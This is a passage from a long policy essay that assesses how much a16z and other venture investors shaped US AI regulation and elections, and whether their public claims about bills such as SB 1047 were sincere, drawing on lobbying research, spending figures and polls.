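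The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a demanding standard for showing regulatory capture. A critic should give a defensible account of what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry worked for that change in a way that could plausibly have caused it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites Carpenter for the point that a rule matching one group's preferences is not enough to establish capture.

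New York's RAISE Act shows how hard it is to tell whether lobbying changed a law. Governor Hochul's amendments cut the maximum penalty by 90%. Industry opponents wanted a weaker law, and a16z had hired lobbyists to work on the bill. But the amendments also brought the Act into line with California's SB 53, which a governor might want anyway so that companies face similar rules in both states. Either motive could have led to the same text. Carpenter's standard would also require a reason to think that the larger penalty served the public better.

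### What studies of lobbying have found

In a field experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested whether donations buy access to Congress. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members who had donated to campaigns. The requests described them, at random, either as donors or only as constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when told that the members were donors.

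Because the assignment was random, the mention of donations almost certainly caused the difference. That fits reports that a16z, whose founders are large political donors, can easily reach senior officials. But the experiment measured only who came to a meeting and did not track how anyone voted afterwards.

Donations can also work through third parties. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues matched grants from companies' charitable foundations with comments on proposed federal regulations between 2003 and 2016. They found three patterns:

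- Shortly after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same regulations as the company.
- The nonprofit's comments were closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were.
- When a company's recent grantees also commented, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comments.

A regulator who doesn't know about the grants may mistake these comments for independent support. The timing in the first pattern makes it less likely that companies simply fund nonprofits that always agreed with them, though a company could still make a grant just when a nonprofit was about to comment anyway. The third pattern is weaker evidence of influence, because an agency can discuss a comment at length and reject it. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies'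 citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Some researchers fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. In their own study, from November 2026, Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and compared citations across groups, holding comment length constant. The table converts their ratios into the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length.

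| Type of commenter | Expected citations | Relative to businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.62 |
| Businesses | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | 1.67 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 2.15 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 2.32 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 2.40 |

Businesses were the largest group of commenters, but they supplied less evidence than every other group except individuals. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. About half of business comments cited something the company itself had produced, and the share was not reliably different in other groups.

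This counts against the idea that companies capture AI policy through public comments alone. But trade associations cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did, and government sources 2.3 times as often, so companies may leave the detailed argument to the groups that represent them. The study also left out reports attached to comments, and it can't capture what companies tell officials in private, though a company that officials call for advice has less need to file a well-sourced comment.

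Tran and colleagues think businesses' calls for "evidence-based policymaking" conflict with how little they cite, and suspect that the calls are partly a delaying tactic. a16z has made such calls, but the study groups businesses together, so it doesn't show how well a16z supports its own comments with citations.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047 is the bill on which lobbying most plausibly had a large effect. The California Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, which left its opponents hoping for a veto. Governor Newsom did veto it, and in his veto message he agreed with the firms on one main point and contradicted them on others.

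| Firms' argument | Newsom's veto message |
|---|---|
| The law should cover uses, not models | Partly agrees, and objects that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings |
| The bill would burden startups | Doesn't mention startups, but warns about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public |
| Congress should take the lead | Disagrees, and accepts that California may need to act alone |
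| Strict rules would help China | Doesn't mention China |
| The bill would harm open-weight models | Doesn't mention them |
| Catastrophic risks are too speculative | Disagrees, and says the state can't wait for a catastrophe |

Newsom also objected that smaller models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. The firms had almost the opposite worry, that the bill would reach small developers. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose account relies on anonymous supporters of the bill, points out that nobody in the debate had asked for stricter rules on small models. One of its sources read the message more generously, as a call to regulate applications instead of the models behind them. a16z takes that position, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who have no known ties to investors, hold a similar view.

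Newsom may also have left his real reasons out of the veto message. At a conference less than two weeks before the veto, he said he was worried about a chilling effect on open-source AI. The firms had made that argument all summer, but so had Li, Meta and several members of Congress.

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and California had more to lose from offending them than from offending an investment firm. They employ many Californians, and the state relies heavily on income tax from people whose pay rises with technology shares. A governor worried about the economy had a reason to listen to these companies regardless of what a16z did.

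Another explanation is that Ron Conway, a venture investor and one of Newsom's closest allies, influenced the decision. According to Astral Codex Ten, Conway lobbied against the bill. In 2021 he helped organise technology companies against the attempt to recall Newsom and gave $200,000 to the campaign opposing it. The blog also names Garry Tan of Y Combinator and the investor Reid Hoffman as influential opponents of the bill. If Conway's lobbying was decisive, a venture capitalist did change the outcome, but through an old friendship rather than the public campaign that a16z and Y Combinator ran.

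The blog's sources called a16z's campaign dishonest, yet described the firm as only one of several major players, and perhaps not the most politically influential. They were on the losing side and had no obvious reason to play down the firm's role. But they weren't in the governor's office, and people who lose a political fight often attribute the loss to favours.

Newsom may also have wanted to write his own rules. On the day he vetoed SB 1047, he announced the advisers who would help him design a replacement, and he signed several narrower AI bills the same month. Many people expected him to run for president, and he had reasons to look both friendly to the technology industry and serious about AI. He vetoed roughly one bill in six that year, so a veto was not unusual.

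Organised opposition as a whole probably caused the veto, because the bill had passed easily and Newsom agreed with its aim. a16z's share of that influence is unknown. Casado's boast that he was "driving the conversation" would be more persuasive if a member of Newsom's staff had confirmed it. The best evidence would be records of who spoke to Newsom in September 2024 and what he said before and after those conversations.

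### Why SB 53 passed a year later

a16z opposed SB 53 too, and Newsom signed it. The firm's opposition was therefore not enough to stop a safety law, even with the same governor and the same author. But the new bill was much weaker, it drew on a report from Newsom's own working group, and the large developers objected less. The Senate had also rejected a federal ban on enforcing state AI laws, and Congress had passed no safety law of its own.

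All of these happened together, so one comparison can't separate their effects. The weaker text probably mattered most, because it also explains why the large developers objected less.

If the firms helped cause the veto of SB 1047, their influence is easier to see in SB 53's contents than in its passage. SB 53's fines, for example, are much lower than those in SB 1047. The veto also delayed California's rules on frontier developers by about a year. But the firms' gain may not last, because the recommendations that California published in November 2026 would restore much of what Newsom vetoed.

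### The contest over Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, out of Congress. He came a close second in June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Micah Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores and he lost, but its spending may have had little to do with the result. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Lasher was expected to beat Bores and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Groups that favour AI safety laws spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

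The result did little for the network's policy aims. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In his victory speech, he told both AI camps he would not take his cues from either.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Calvin has an interest in that conclusion, and $19 million of advertising supporting Bores could also explain the rise. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future had not celebrated Bores's defeat. Asked about it, the network's co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who wanted a national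 framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both camps were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them, while the other camp was promising them support.

There is little public evidence that the warning worked. Hochul signed the RAISE Act four months after Leading the Future launched, and Illinois later passed its own frontier law. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his race for the state Senate in June after criticising AI super PACs and defying White House pressure to drop a transparency bill. But a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record, so nobody can count any laws that fear of the network prevented.

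### Why the spending totals differ

Reports on the 2026 elections give figures for AI money ranging from tens of millions of dollars to $250 million. Most of these figures are compatible because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $250 million | All cryptocurrency and AI super PACs |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides, in House and Senate races |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, its pro-safety rival, in primaries only |
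| About $37 million | Leading the Future alone, in primaries and the general election |
| $27 million | AI groups for and against Bores |

The largest figure, $250 million, covers both cryptocurrency and AI groups and comes from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. White later reported that cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of it, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That matches the $79 million in Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*, which comes from White's tracker. The $50.7 million is from Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. The $37 million estimate is the sum of the $27.4 million that Leading the Future had spent on primaries and the roughly $10 million that Stan reports for the general election.

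Totals for the Bores race vary for the same reason. Three AI groups spent $19 million on his behalf (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026), and about $15 million of that came from Public First, according to Stan. Sledge counts only the two main networks and reports $21.3 million spent for and against him. That is still about $2 million less than Stan's figures imply, perhaps because Stan and Sledge relied on different filings.

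Leading the Future spent $37 million, about 30 per cent of what it had planned. In March it intended to spend $125 million, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It still had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and finished with just over $20 million. The campaign therefore doesn't show what the full $125 million could have achieved.

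### The network's wins and losses

Leading the Future stresses its victories in primaries. In March, three Republicans it had backed with at least $500,000 each won in Texas and North Carolina, and the network told Axios it was "proud to back three successful candidates". Fox News then reported that the network would spend $1.5 million on Republican primaries in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, where its money might make more difference because the candidates it supported faced challengers.

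The network did worse in Illinois that month. AI and cryptocurrency groups "spent big and lost often" in the state's Democratic primaries, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

Spending on a primary can be a good investment in a district that always elects Republicans, because the primary effectively chooses the member of Congress and relatively few people vote in it. But the network's victories do not show that voters endorsed its position on AI regulation. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one of the network's advertisements called the Texas candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and hinted at AI only in a line about technology investment to "defeat China". Gober may still feel grateful to the network for its support.

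Win rates are an even poorer guide. A super PAC that backs 40 candidates with a 95 per cent chance of winning and five with a 50 per cent chance can expect to win 40.5 of 45 races, or 90 per cent, even if it changes no votes. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy and shows how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that a16z also funds, used it. Fairshake claimed to have won about 92 per cent of its races in 2026. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

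AI groups also mostly avoided competitive races in the autumn. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and linked their caution to public anger about data centres and jobs.

The exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate and she lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million. White published the morning after the election, a day before Stan, so the lower figure may lack some late filings. The network also spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout in the primary for North Carolina's 1st district, and she lost in November.

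Several defeats listed as AI losses were losses for other groups. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, backed losing Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas. By White's count, AI and cryptocurrency groups together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but cryptocurrency groups spent more than $64 million of that on the Ohio Senate race.

The firms' campaign against Scott Wiener's bills did not stop him from winning a seat in Congress in November. But San Francisco voters heavily favor Democrats and had already elected him to the state Senate, so his victory is weak evidence of how voters elsewhere see AI safety laws.

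### Separating the money from the national swing

The November defeats came in a very good year for Democrats. They flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, and won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections* (Zimmermann, 2026) attributes the result to President Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs.

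Donors also couldn't have known how large the swing would be. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, writes that the national climate was a little more than four points better for Democrats than public information had suggested. A Republican who led by three points in a seemingly accurate poll would therefore have lost by about one. Donors who backed that candidate made a reasonable choice, and the defeat doesn't show that their money did harm.

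A comparison between the two AI camps supports the same conclusion. Public First also backed Republicans, and Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either camp in the closest races lost. If support for weak AI rules had been the main problem, the Republicans Public First backed should have done clearly better. Public First nevertheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", without accounting for the swing. Fairshake's win rate has a similar problem because it doesn't account for the safe seats.

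AI played some part in the election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped Democrats in important races. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But people can oppose data centres because of their effect on water or electricity bills without having a view on safety plans for frontier models. A better test would compare Graham's result with those of similar Republicans who had no AI money behind them.

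AI money may have helped some candidates in little-noticed primaries, but Leading the Future's main candidate in a competitive race still lost. Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the network's largest donors, went further than this evidence supports when he said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Whether public opinion moved

If the firms' arguments had persuaded the public, support for regulation, or at least worry about AI, should have fallen since 2023. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans for several years whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Gallup asked in spring 2025 whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. Rogelberg reports that NBC News asked voters in March 2026 whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

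| Date | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Pew | 37% more concerned than excited |
| 2023 | Pew | 52% more concerned than excited |
| 2024 | Californians on SB 1047 | 62% for, 25% against |
| Spring 2025 | Gallup | 80% for keeping rules, even if AI develops more slowly |
| 2025 | Pew | 50% more concerned than excited |
| March 2026 | NBC News | 57% said risks outweigh benefits |

Only Pew's figures show a trend, because the other polls asked different questions of different groups. Concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023. It then fell from 52 to 50 per cent while the firms were campaigning, a change too small to mean much. Nothing in these polls suggests that the public moved towards the firms' position, though concern might have risen further if nobody had argued against regulation.

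The wording of a poll question can matter as much as the poll's date. Astral Codex Ten complains that opponents of SB 1047 released a poll with a heavily slanted description of the bill. Supporters and opponents then agreed on a fair wording, which produced the 62 to 25 result. But few respondents can have known much about the bill, so the figure probably reflects a general wish for safety rules more than a judgement on its clauses.

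Few people base their vote on AI. In 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues. AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, but it still ranked 29th, according to Rogelberg.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business lobbies do best on issues voters aren't watching, because politicians can then side with an industry at little political risk. That would help explain why a16z reportedly shaped an executive order while the super PAC its founders fund struggled in a closely watched Senate race. It also implies that the firm's advantage will shrink if AI keeps rising on voters' list of concerns.

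## Whether the critics believe what they say

An official who calls a16z for advice can't check every claim herself, so she needs to know whether the firm is trying to tell her the truth.

The people in a firm with hundreds of employees don't all believe the same things or know the same amount about a bill. The lawyer who drafts a letter may know exactly what a clause in the bill means, while the founder who signs the letter may never have read the clause.

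### Five states of mind

Suppose a bill would punish company officers only for lying to the state, and an investor wants a legislator to vote against it. The table lists five states of mind the investor might be in.

| State | What the investor thinks | What he tells the legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | He knows that honest founders would be safe | "Founders could go to prison for honest mistakes" |
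| Misleading with a true statement | He knows that honest founders would be safe | "This bill could send founders to prison" |
| Indifference to truth | He hasn't read the bill and doesn't care what it requires | "Founders could go to prison for honest mistakes" |
| Motivated reasoning | He reads the bill looking for faults, misreads a clause and believes his misreading | "Founders could go to prison for honest mistakes" |
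| Sincere belief that pays | He has read the bill fairly and would oppose it even if he had no investments | "This bill would slow down good companies" |

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 essay *On Bullshit* defines bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever serves his purpose and may be right by accident. Frankfurt thought this made bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying.

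Motivated reasoning is harder to recognise because the speaker believes what he says. In a 1995 experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs the same file on a motorcycle accident and offered them money for predicting the judge's award accurately. People playing the injured rider predicted higher awards than people playing the defendant. The gap was more than twice as wide when people learned their role before reading the file as when they learned it afterwards. Pairs who learned their roles first failed to settle in 28 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for the other pairs.

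A financial stake can change how an honest person interprets a document, especially if they have the stake before they read it. Everyone at a16z who read SB 1047 already worked for a firm with money in AI startups.

### What an outsider can tell apart

Anyone can show that a public statement about a bill is false or misleading by comparing it with the bill's text. Showing that the statement was a lie also requires evidence of what the speaker knew. Some of the clearest proof that tobacco companies had deceived the public about smoking came from internal documents they had to hand over in lawsuits. No comparable documents have emerged from a16z or Y Combinator.

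Motivated reasoning and sincere belief are the hardest to separate, because speakers may not know which one explains their own views. Babcock and colleagues could detect the bias only because they assigned the roles at random. Investors choose their investments, so outsiders have to rely on weaker tests.

Witnesses may not settle the matter either. Collin McCune, a16z's chief lobbyist, attended the meeting with Biden officials that Andreessen has described. He said on a16z's podcast that everything the founders had said about it was "a hundred percent true and accurate", but his own account was milder. He recalled powerful officials believing that only two or three companies would be able to compete, and wanting to restrict those companies tightly. He didn't mention anyone telling investors not to fund startups.

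In July 2024, Horowitz had also described a belief, saying officials were sure that "startups aren't going to be important". Mike Masnick quotes him in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, a hostile column from June 2026. Andreessen's account in late 2024 went further, adding a plan and a warning not to invest. Honest people often remember events more dramatically as they retell them, so the differences don't show that anyone lied. McCune's support makes it more likely that a troubling conversation took place, but he works for Andreessen and can't settle what the officials meant.

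### Three explanations of the firms' record

a16z's own explanation is that the belief came first and the investments followed. People who expect AI to do enormous good will naturally put money into it and oppose laws that they think would slow it down. They also have a reason to want safe products. Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that each a16z fund lasts ten years, so a boom followed by a crash "because of many examples of harms" would ruin its returns. McCune tells lawmakers that the firm's interests match the country's, though he admits this sounds like "pitching my book", or talking up his own investments.

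The argument about ten-year funds is a good reason to believe that a16z wants to avoid scandals that frighten customers away, but a weaker reason to trust its judgement about catastrophes. An investor can lose only what it has invested. If a16z had $1 billion in a company with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, its expected loss would be $10 million, while the expected damage would be $1 billion.

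Those who accuse the firms of insincerity point mainly to false claims that kept circulating after experts had refuted them. A firm with its own lawyers and engineers could easily have checked what SB 1047 required or whether researchers understood how AI models work. Masnick argues that Andreessen and Horowitz wanted access to power more than any particular policy. He points out that they spent part of their July 2024 podcast complaining that Biden and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission wouldn't meet them.

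Masnick also cites the investor Jason Calacanis, who explained Silicon Valley's anger at the last administration by saying, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." The remark is suggestive, but Calacanis was describing investors in general and said he was explaining their view rather than his own. The founders had also met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, so the administration hadn't shut them out completely.

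Selective hiring could produce much of the same record without any dishonesty. If 30 of 100 policy experts think safety laws do more harm than good, and a firm hires ten of those 30, its policy staff will all sincerely hold that view. Perault's career fits this pattern. He read *The Little Tech Agenda* when it came out in July 2024, found it "almost a recruiting vehicle", and joined the firm that November.

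Firms can also select among arguments that their staff sincerely believe. Andreessen noticed in 2023 that officials became friendlier to technology companies when he mentioned China, which gave him a reason to mention it more often. Such selection doesn't explain as well why someone would keep promoting a claim after admitting it was wrong.

### Whether the view came before the stake

If someone held a view before it could make him money, the money is unlikely to have caused it. Some of the critics dismissed fears about AI years before SB 1047 was introduced in 2024. In 2015, about three years before he launched AI Fund, Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yann LeCun co-wrote an article called *Don't Fear the Terminator* in 2019. Both had an interest in AI's success, since Ng worked for Baidu and LeCun for Facebook at the time, but neither was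 responding to a law that threatened his employer.

Andreessen's distrust of regulation is also older than the fight over AI. In *It's Time to Build*, an essay from April 2020, he blamed regulatory capture for keeping new companies out of important industries. By then, however, he had been founding or funding technology companies for more than 25 years, almost his whole adult life, so nobody can say what he would think without a stake in startups.

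The test also provides little evidence about specific claims. A long-standing dislike of regulation may be sincere, but it doesn't show that a16z's staff believed what they wrote about fine-tuning or kill switches. The firm already had investments in AI when they made those claims.

Perault changed his mind on one point after he joined. He told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he had previously heard of policymakers who expected only a handful of companies to build frontier models, but "didn't think it was a real thing". He then heard the idea from someone working on the EU's AI rules, and on an earlier episode of the podcast. Those are good reasons to change one's mind, but a person whose job is to defend startups is also more likely to notice such remarks and find them alarming.

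### Whether the speakers corrected their errors

a16z has a mixed record on correcting its mistakes. In its August 2024 letter, it conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury and moved to a narrower argument about willfulness. People who care about accuracy do this, even if the narrower argument was also weak.

The claim that researchers had "resolved" the black box problem is the worst example. a16z is not known to have corrected it, and Casado reportedly kept it on his Twitter profile for months after conceding it was wrong.

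An uncorrected error is better evidence of carelessness than of lying, because liars and careless people both have little reason to issue a correction. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 20 per cent of speakers who care about accuracy would leave such an error standing, compared with 80 per cent of those who are indifferent to truth and 95 per cent of liars. An indifferent speaker would then be four times as likely as a careful one to leave it standing, but a liar would be only about 1.2 times as likely as an indifferent speaker to do so.

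If the report about Casado's profile is right, sincere belief can't explain why the claim stayed there after he conceded the point. Indifference probably explains it better than a plan to deceive, since a determined liar would have had no reason to concede. He may also have forgotten about the post.

The firm has sometimes changed its position without acknowledging an error. In a 2024 letter, it argued that SB 1047 was unnecessary partly because existing law covered the gravest harms. A year later, Perault said on a16z's podcast that existing law was "a good place to start" but "probably not where we end". He may have learned something in between, but a reader of the 2024 letter would not know the firm had become less confident.

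### Whether the principle held when it was costly

It is hard to tell whether someone believes a principle that always serves their interests, so the most useful cases are those in which a16z would have lost money or annoyed an ally by sticking to its stated principles.

By the spring of 2023, when Altman asked Congress to license the most capable models, a16z had bought shares in OpenAI. If licensing protects large companies, as Andreessen argued that summer, it should have made those shares more valuable. He attacked the idea anyway, which is some evidence that he meant what he said. But a16z also owned stakes in many smaller companies. If licensing had added $50 million to the value of its OpenAI shares and taken $500 million off its other investments, a16z would still have gained by opposing it.

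Perault says a16z's agenda doesn't favour companies by size, and that "when you agree with us, we'll support you". This explains why the firm can side with Microsoft or Meta on one bill and oppose them on another. It also makes the principle harder to test, since almost any alliance is consistent with it.

a16z's position on chip export controls is harder to reconcile with a concern about China. A firm that mainly wanted to stay ahead of China would have a strong reason to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, because DeepSeek's founder named those controls as his company's main problem. McCune was noncommittal about the Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to limit chip exports to most of the world. He said that many people had thought it too restrictive and that a16z had spent most of its time on rules for models instead.

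He did support limiting American investment in Chinese companies, but this would do little harm to a16z, which invests mainly in American ones. Calling for tighter chip controls might have hurt the firm more, because Sacks, an important ally, was a vocal supporter of loosening them, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A channel run by a16z has carried a discussion of chip sales to China, but that doesn't establish the firm's own position. a16z has put much more effort into the version of the argument that helps the companies it funds, though none of this shows that its concern about China is insincere.

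The firm's investments also raise doubts about its promise to support action against harmful uses of AI. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), the Midas Project's survey of 18 of those investments, accuses several of breaking or evading existing laws. Its examples include a bot farm that passes off AI-generated advertisements as posts by real people, and a platform hosting thousands of deepfake models, 96 per cent of which target identifiable women. The Midas Project campaigns against the industry and chose what it considered the worst cases, so the survey isn't a fair sample of the portfolio. A better test of the promise would be whether a16z supports enforcement against companies it partly owns.

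### The halt to Anthropic's models in June 2026

Andreessen and Horowitz cited Trump's promise to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which included a reporting requirement, as one reason for supporting him in 2024. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The clearest test of whether they believed their own arguments came when his administration did something that a16z had warned against under Biden.

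His administration began to reconsider in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Platformer reports that officials discussed a formal government review of new models before release, an idea that some of them had mocked a year earlier.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to make it safe for the public. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw its models, and then barred foreign nationals from using them.

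Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The US government's controls on the models were the first time it had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the government lifted them about two and a half weeks later.

OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's AI policy in the White House, wrote that the administration had in effect created a licensing system. Ball added, in a passage Masnick quotes, that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

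a16z had strong reasons to object. It had opposed licensing since 2023, and in September 2025 McCune had called proposals for export controls on models "very concerning", mainly because they might stop American companies from publishing open-weight models. Small companies also had a particular grievance about the new federal process for reviewing models. Another column in Techdirt quotes reporting that it left AI startups in the dark and might favour larger companies.

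Andreessen is not known to have publicly criticized the halt that month. He posted a long satire on X that set out exaggerated cases for and against AI regulation and, according to Coinlive, reached no single conclusion. On 25 June, with the controls still in force, he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its announcement, *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), described him as an adviser to the president.

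a16z's summary of the talk, Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), in *Beyond P(doom)*, reports that he named regulation and policy choices among the main barriers to progress. It lists export controls among the topics but doesn't mention the halt. Four days after the talk, Masnick wrote that he could find no public sign that Andreessen or Horowitz regretted supporting Trump.

The firm's media arm kept arguing for its general principle. In July it published an interview, *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), in which the former Microsoft executive argued that governments were rushing to regulate a technology they didn't yet understand. Eleven days earlier it had replayed a 2025 conversation with Sacks about the administration's approach to AI in *Replay 2025* (Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues, 2026).

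The founders have two reasonable defences. They may have objected in private, which would make sense for a firm whose lobbyist the White House often calls first, and the controls did end quickly. Horowitz could also argue that the government was responding to evidence, since Amazon had documented a real flaw in a model with dangerous abilities. That would be consistent with his statement in July 2024 that "when things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them".

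Another possible defence is deference to elected leaders, but a16z didn't defer to California's elected legislators when they passed SB 1047. In Semafor's *Tech CEOs need to leave their ‘God complex’ behind*, the a16z partner David Ulevitch attributes this kind of deference to "other people", who trust the democratic system to oversee the government's use of technology because voters elect the leaders who make the laws.

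The firm also had little financial reason to object. The halt hurt Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and SpaceX, and a16z had stakes in OpenAI and in Cursor, which SpaceX agreed to buy that month. Objecting would also have meant criticising an ally.

Andreessen and Horowitz attacked Biden over a reporting requirement but are not known to have criticised Trump for stopping a model's release altogether. This is the accusers' best evidence that alliances affect how a16z applies its principles. But it doesn't show that the founders never believed in those principles, since people often stay quiet when an ally does something they dislike. The charge would be considerably weaker if either founder had criticised the halt in June, or if records showed that they objected privately.

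### What two insiders have said

John O'Farrell was the first general partner Andreessen and Horowitz hired. On 11 June 2026, the day before the halt, he criticized his former colleagues' political spending in a New York Times essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy* (O'Farrell, 2026). He argues that Leading the Future exists to intimidate politicians who try to regulate AI, rather than to argue for a policy, and points to its advertisements against Alex Bores, which hardly mentioned AI.

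O'Farrell writes that he understands "the fear driving this spending", because bad regulation could hobble a valuable technology and politicians have sometimes regulated technology badly. He doesn't accuse his former partners of lying about their beliefs. He knows the founders well and was criticising them at the time, so his view supports the firm's account of its motives. But he argues that sincere fear doesn't justify the method. He suggests the money could instead pay for university courses on AI for politicians and the public, or for research into how to share AI's economic gains.

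He also opposes the spending by Public First, the rival network that favours AI safety laws, although he understands why its donors want to respond. This makes it harder to dismiss him as a partisan of the other side. But he isn't neutral. He discloses that he may fund efforts to expose the AI lobby, and he still calls some of the people he criticises friends, which might lead him to judge their motives kindly.

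In December 2024, four days after telling a conference that investors like him shouldn't drive the debate, a16z partner Martin Casado published an article on how to regulate AI (Casado, 2024). Publishing one article is consistent with taking part in the debate without driving it. But eight months later a16z helped launch Leading the Future, which is harder to reconcile with his remark.

Casado was less dogmatic at the conference than his campaign had been. *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* (Brice, 2024) reports him saying that making developers liable for their models would break with 30 to 40 years of policy, but that "maybe it's something worth doing with AI, maybe". Someone only reciting his firm's position would have had little reason to concede this, though it may have been easier to concede after Newsom vetoed the bill.

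### Whether people without a stake agree

If people with nothing to gain agree with a16z, money isn't needed to explain why anyone would. Narayanan and Kapoor are the best example. They have no known investor ties and share the firm's doubts about restricting models, but they want developers to disclose more, while a16z opposed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. Their agreement shows that a person can sincerely hold part of the firm's position. It doesn't support the false claims about prison or the black box problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor didn't make.

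Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who shared the stage with Casado, is a less independent example, because a16z's cryptocurrency fund invested in 2018 in Oasis Labs, a company she founded. She complained that in a year lawmakers had considered 120 federal proposals on AI and 600 more in 45 states, many of them rushed. But her proposal calls for more transparency about how companies design and develop AI, so she doesn't share the firm's view that the law should leave development alone.

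Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Perault for The Cognitive Revolution, worries about humans losing control of AI, but he shares a16z's enthusiasm for technology and its fear of concentrated power. The firm had recently bought the network that carries his podcast, though he told listeners that nobody had pressed him to invite Perault and that no topic was off limits.

Labenz thinks most of their disagreement is about facts, such as how powerful AI will become, how soon, and whether only a few very large companies will be able to build the best models. If he is right, two honest people could support opposite laws because they expect different things to happen. Labenz said he would change his policy views if researchers solved the problem of controlling AI. The host of a16z's podcast asked Perault whether any breakthrough could convince him that regulating use wasn't enough. Perault called it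 "conceivable" and mentioned marginal risk, but didn't name a result that would change his mind.

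## Whether funding should count against an argument, on either side

A sincere person can still be wrong, and a financial stake makes some mistakes more likely. So even a legislator who is sure that a16z's staff are sincere has to decide whether to trust them less because of who pays them. The answer depends on whether they are offering her an argument or testimony.

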